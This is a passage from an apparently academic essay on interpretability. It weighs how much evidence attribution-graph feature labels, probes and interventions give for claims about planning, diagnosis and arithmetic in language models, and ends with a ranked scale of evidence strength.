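A claim about an inferential role depends on the labels of a feature's neighbours as well as its own. To say that Haiku goes from a patient's findings to preeclampsia and then to a useful question, we need labels for the five groups of findings, for the disease and for the two further signs. If each of these eight labels had an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be

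0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

The 90% figure is invented, and one wrong label would not always make the whole account wrong. But an account based on a graph can be doubtful even when each label looks quite reliable.

Mislabelling a feature can completely change the role it appears to play. When Anthropic's researchers labelled addition features from passages of text alone, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a "sum ends in 5" feature, because a number ending in 5 often came next. This mistake would have removed the lookup step from the account by treating a combination of inputs as a result. They discovered it only because they could check the feature on all 10,000 sums. The same check isn't possible for diagnosis or poetry, because nobody can list every possible patient or couplet.

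A feature's effect can be the opposite of what its activity suggests. In the Dallas graph, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that is active where "Austin" is the likely next word but makes that word less likely. Someone who looked only at when the feature is active would probably label it "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suspect that it regulates the model's confidence.

Labels can also be too broad. Anthropic's researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during". They found many features that could have been labeled "say during", but none that was active on all twelve prompts. Two prompts might therefore use the same mechanism through different features, so failing to find a shared feature is not good evidence that a model uses separate tables.

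An automatic label can be accurate and still miss the feature's role. Annotating one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, so Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini instead. The model described each feature from five text passages and the words the feature promotes or suppresses, then sorted the descriptions into named groups.

They tried this on about 200 addition problems in Gemma-2-2B. Another language model then classified the names of the resulting groups:

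| What the group's name describes | Groups | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A surface token, such as a digit or plus sign | 1,228 | 65% |
| A number to output | 542 | 29% |
| An arithmetic mechanism | 12 | 1% |
| Something else | 103 | 5% |

These groups scored well on the standard measures. On 20 of the graphs, a language model given a group's description picked the feature that belonged to the group from ten candidates 87% of the time (chance is 10%). It also identified the passages that activated the group's features with 70% accuracy (chance is 50%). Patel and colleagues conclude that the measures test whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation.

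This doesn't prove that the graphs contained hundreds of mechanisms that the labels didn't describe. Gemma-2-2B is a small model and may not add numbers the same way Haiku does. But the labelling procedure was bound to have limited success, because it left out each feature's layer, position in the prompt and connections to other features. Even an accurate description of what activates a feature covers only part of its role.

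Researchers can establish that one feature acts on another without knowing what either represents. In the Dallas swaps, the path starts and ends with ordinary words, and the prompt that supplied the new features gives some independent support for the label given to the features in between. Doubts about labels matter more for claims that a feature performs a particular kind of step, such as weighing evidence or marking 9 as an intermediate result.

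### Content, computation and guidance

Even if the label "rabbit" is right, that doesn't establish that the model plans. Sion separates three claims that people often treat as one. Future-directed content means the model's activity contains information about a possible later state. Prospective computation means the model constructs, updates or organises that information. Causal guidance means the information helps determine what the model does. Evidence for one claim doesn't by itself establish another.

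Sion's experiments tested only content. Gemma-4-31B-it was given a small text map and chose between two first moves, A and B. The experiments tested whether a probe could use the model's activity just before its answer to identify a point on the route the model had not chosen.

In the main test, the probe had to be right on both maps in a related pair. It was right on both for 2.0% of 293 pairs, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. A simple decoder that used only a few features of the text and the model's choice reached 19.5%. The probe failed the success criterion that Sion had set in advance. But later checks showed that the probe couldn't reliably identify even points named in the prompt, so its failure is little evidence about what the model represents.

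An improved probe was right on both maps in about 69% of pairs, but this result was ambiguous too, because the probe might have been reading the chosen route. Each map had only two points at the relevant distance, one on each route, and a control that identified the chosen point and picked the other one did better, at 82%.

Sion then changed the maps so that either of two points on the unchosen route could lead to the reward. Switching which point led there changed neither the model's choice nor the activity at the names of the two points. A decoder that relied only on the choice and that activity would therefore give the same answer for both maps and be right exactly half the time. The new probe did not do detectably better, although this time it had passed its checks, including 75.6% accuracy on the corresponding question about the chosen route.

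The last result is more informative than the first, but it covers only one kind of probe, one model and one position in the text. The probe reached 70.3% when the rules that differed between the two maps came earlier in the prompt, so the information seems to be readable in some arrangements. Sion treats both results as exploratory and did not test whether the model simulates routes or uses information about them to choose.

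The Haiku couplet has almost the opposite pattern of evidence. Changing the "rabbit" features changes the line, which is good evidence of guidance and some evidence of content. The evidence of computation is weaker, because rhyme features activate both "rabbit" and "habit" but no experiment shows the model comparing the two. In most of the open models, by contrast, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break but the model made little use of it there, so they have content at that position without much guidance.

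A goal-linked role requires guidance, so the couplet provides the right type of evidence for it. But evidence of guidance doesn't show what kind of state is guiding the behavior. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, discuss the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. For example, an engineer might treat a bridge as unsafe until someone inspects it, without believing it is unsafe. Belief should change with the evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Either could guide the same action on a given occasion, so a probe that finds the information won't distinguish them.

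Friedman and Duede conclude that evidence from inside a model is too fragile unless researchers also test the model's behaviour across many contexts. This is a fair criticism of graphs for single prompts. It applies less to interventions, which partly test behaviour, but most of the Haiku interventions also covered only a few contexts. Whether "rabbit" is a goal or a forecast is the same kind of question as whether the engineer believes or accepts something. To answer it, researchers would have to vary the situation until a goal and a forecast led to different lines.

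### Support from other methods

The simplest case gives the best reply to worries about hand-picked examples and strong interventions. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half with an American state as the middle step and half with a country. Their automatic procedure found a group of features for the middle step in 97 of the graphs. Setting those features to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely, including on questions that Gemma-2-2B had got wrong. These changes are much milder than the ones in the Haiku experiments, and nobody had picked the questions because their graphs looked good.

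They also repeated the labelling on graphs built from the model's own neurons, which avoids distortion by the transcoder. This worked less well. The procedure placed only 22% of the neurons in groups, compared with 60% of the transcoder features, and it found no group for Vermont in a question about Burlington. Evidently the middle step is often present without a transcoder, but harder to recognise.

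The other cases have some independent support. Researchers found neurons for exact last digits in an unmodified Llama model. They also changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B by copying whole activations, which requires no features or labels. So the intermediate steps are not just products of Anthropic's tools. The replications provide less support for the more detailed claims about what those steps do, especially for diagnosis.

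### What a claim about a role needs

The available kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. A probe can read the information from the model's activity. This may show content, provided that the probe could not have worked it out from something else.

2. An attribution graph connects the feature to suitable causes and effects. This is a hypothesis about a role, and it depends on the labels of all the features involved.

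3. Suppressing the feature changes the output in a way that fits the hypothesis. The preeclampsia features have passed this test. The result is more convincing if the model gives a sensible alternative answer than if it merely gets worse.

4. Replacing the feature with another produces the particular output that the new feature's label predicts. The Texas features, the planned rhyme and the "6 plus 9" feature have all passed.

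5. The result holds on prompts chosen in advance, with changes of roughly natural size and with more than one method. The middle step of a two-step recall comes closest to this standard, which means that the baseline is better established than the cases that are supposed to be richer.

6. The feature passes a test on which the rival accounts predict different outputs. Addition has the best evidence of this kind, because the sum from a question about months also works in a plain sum, which separate tables for the two tasks would not predict. The corresponding tests for the planned rhyme and the diagnosis would be to insert words that make "rabbit" an awkward ending, and to change only the rival disease.
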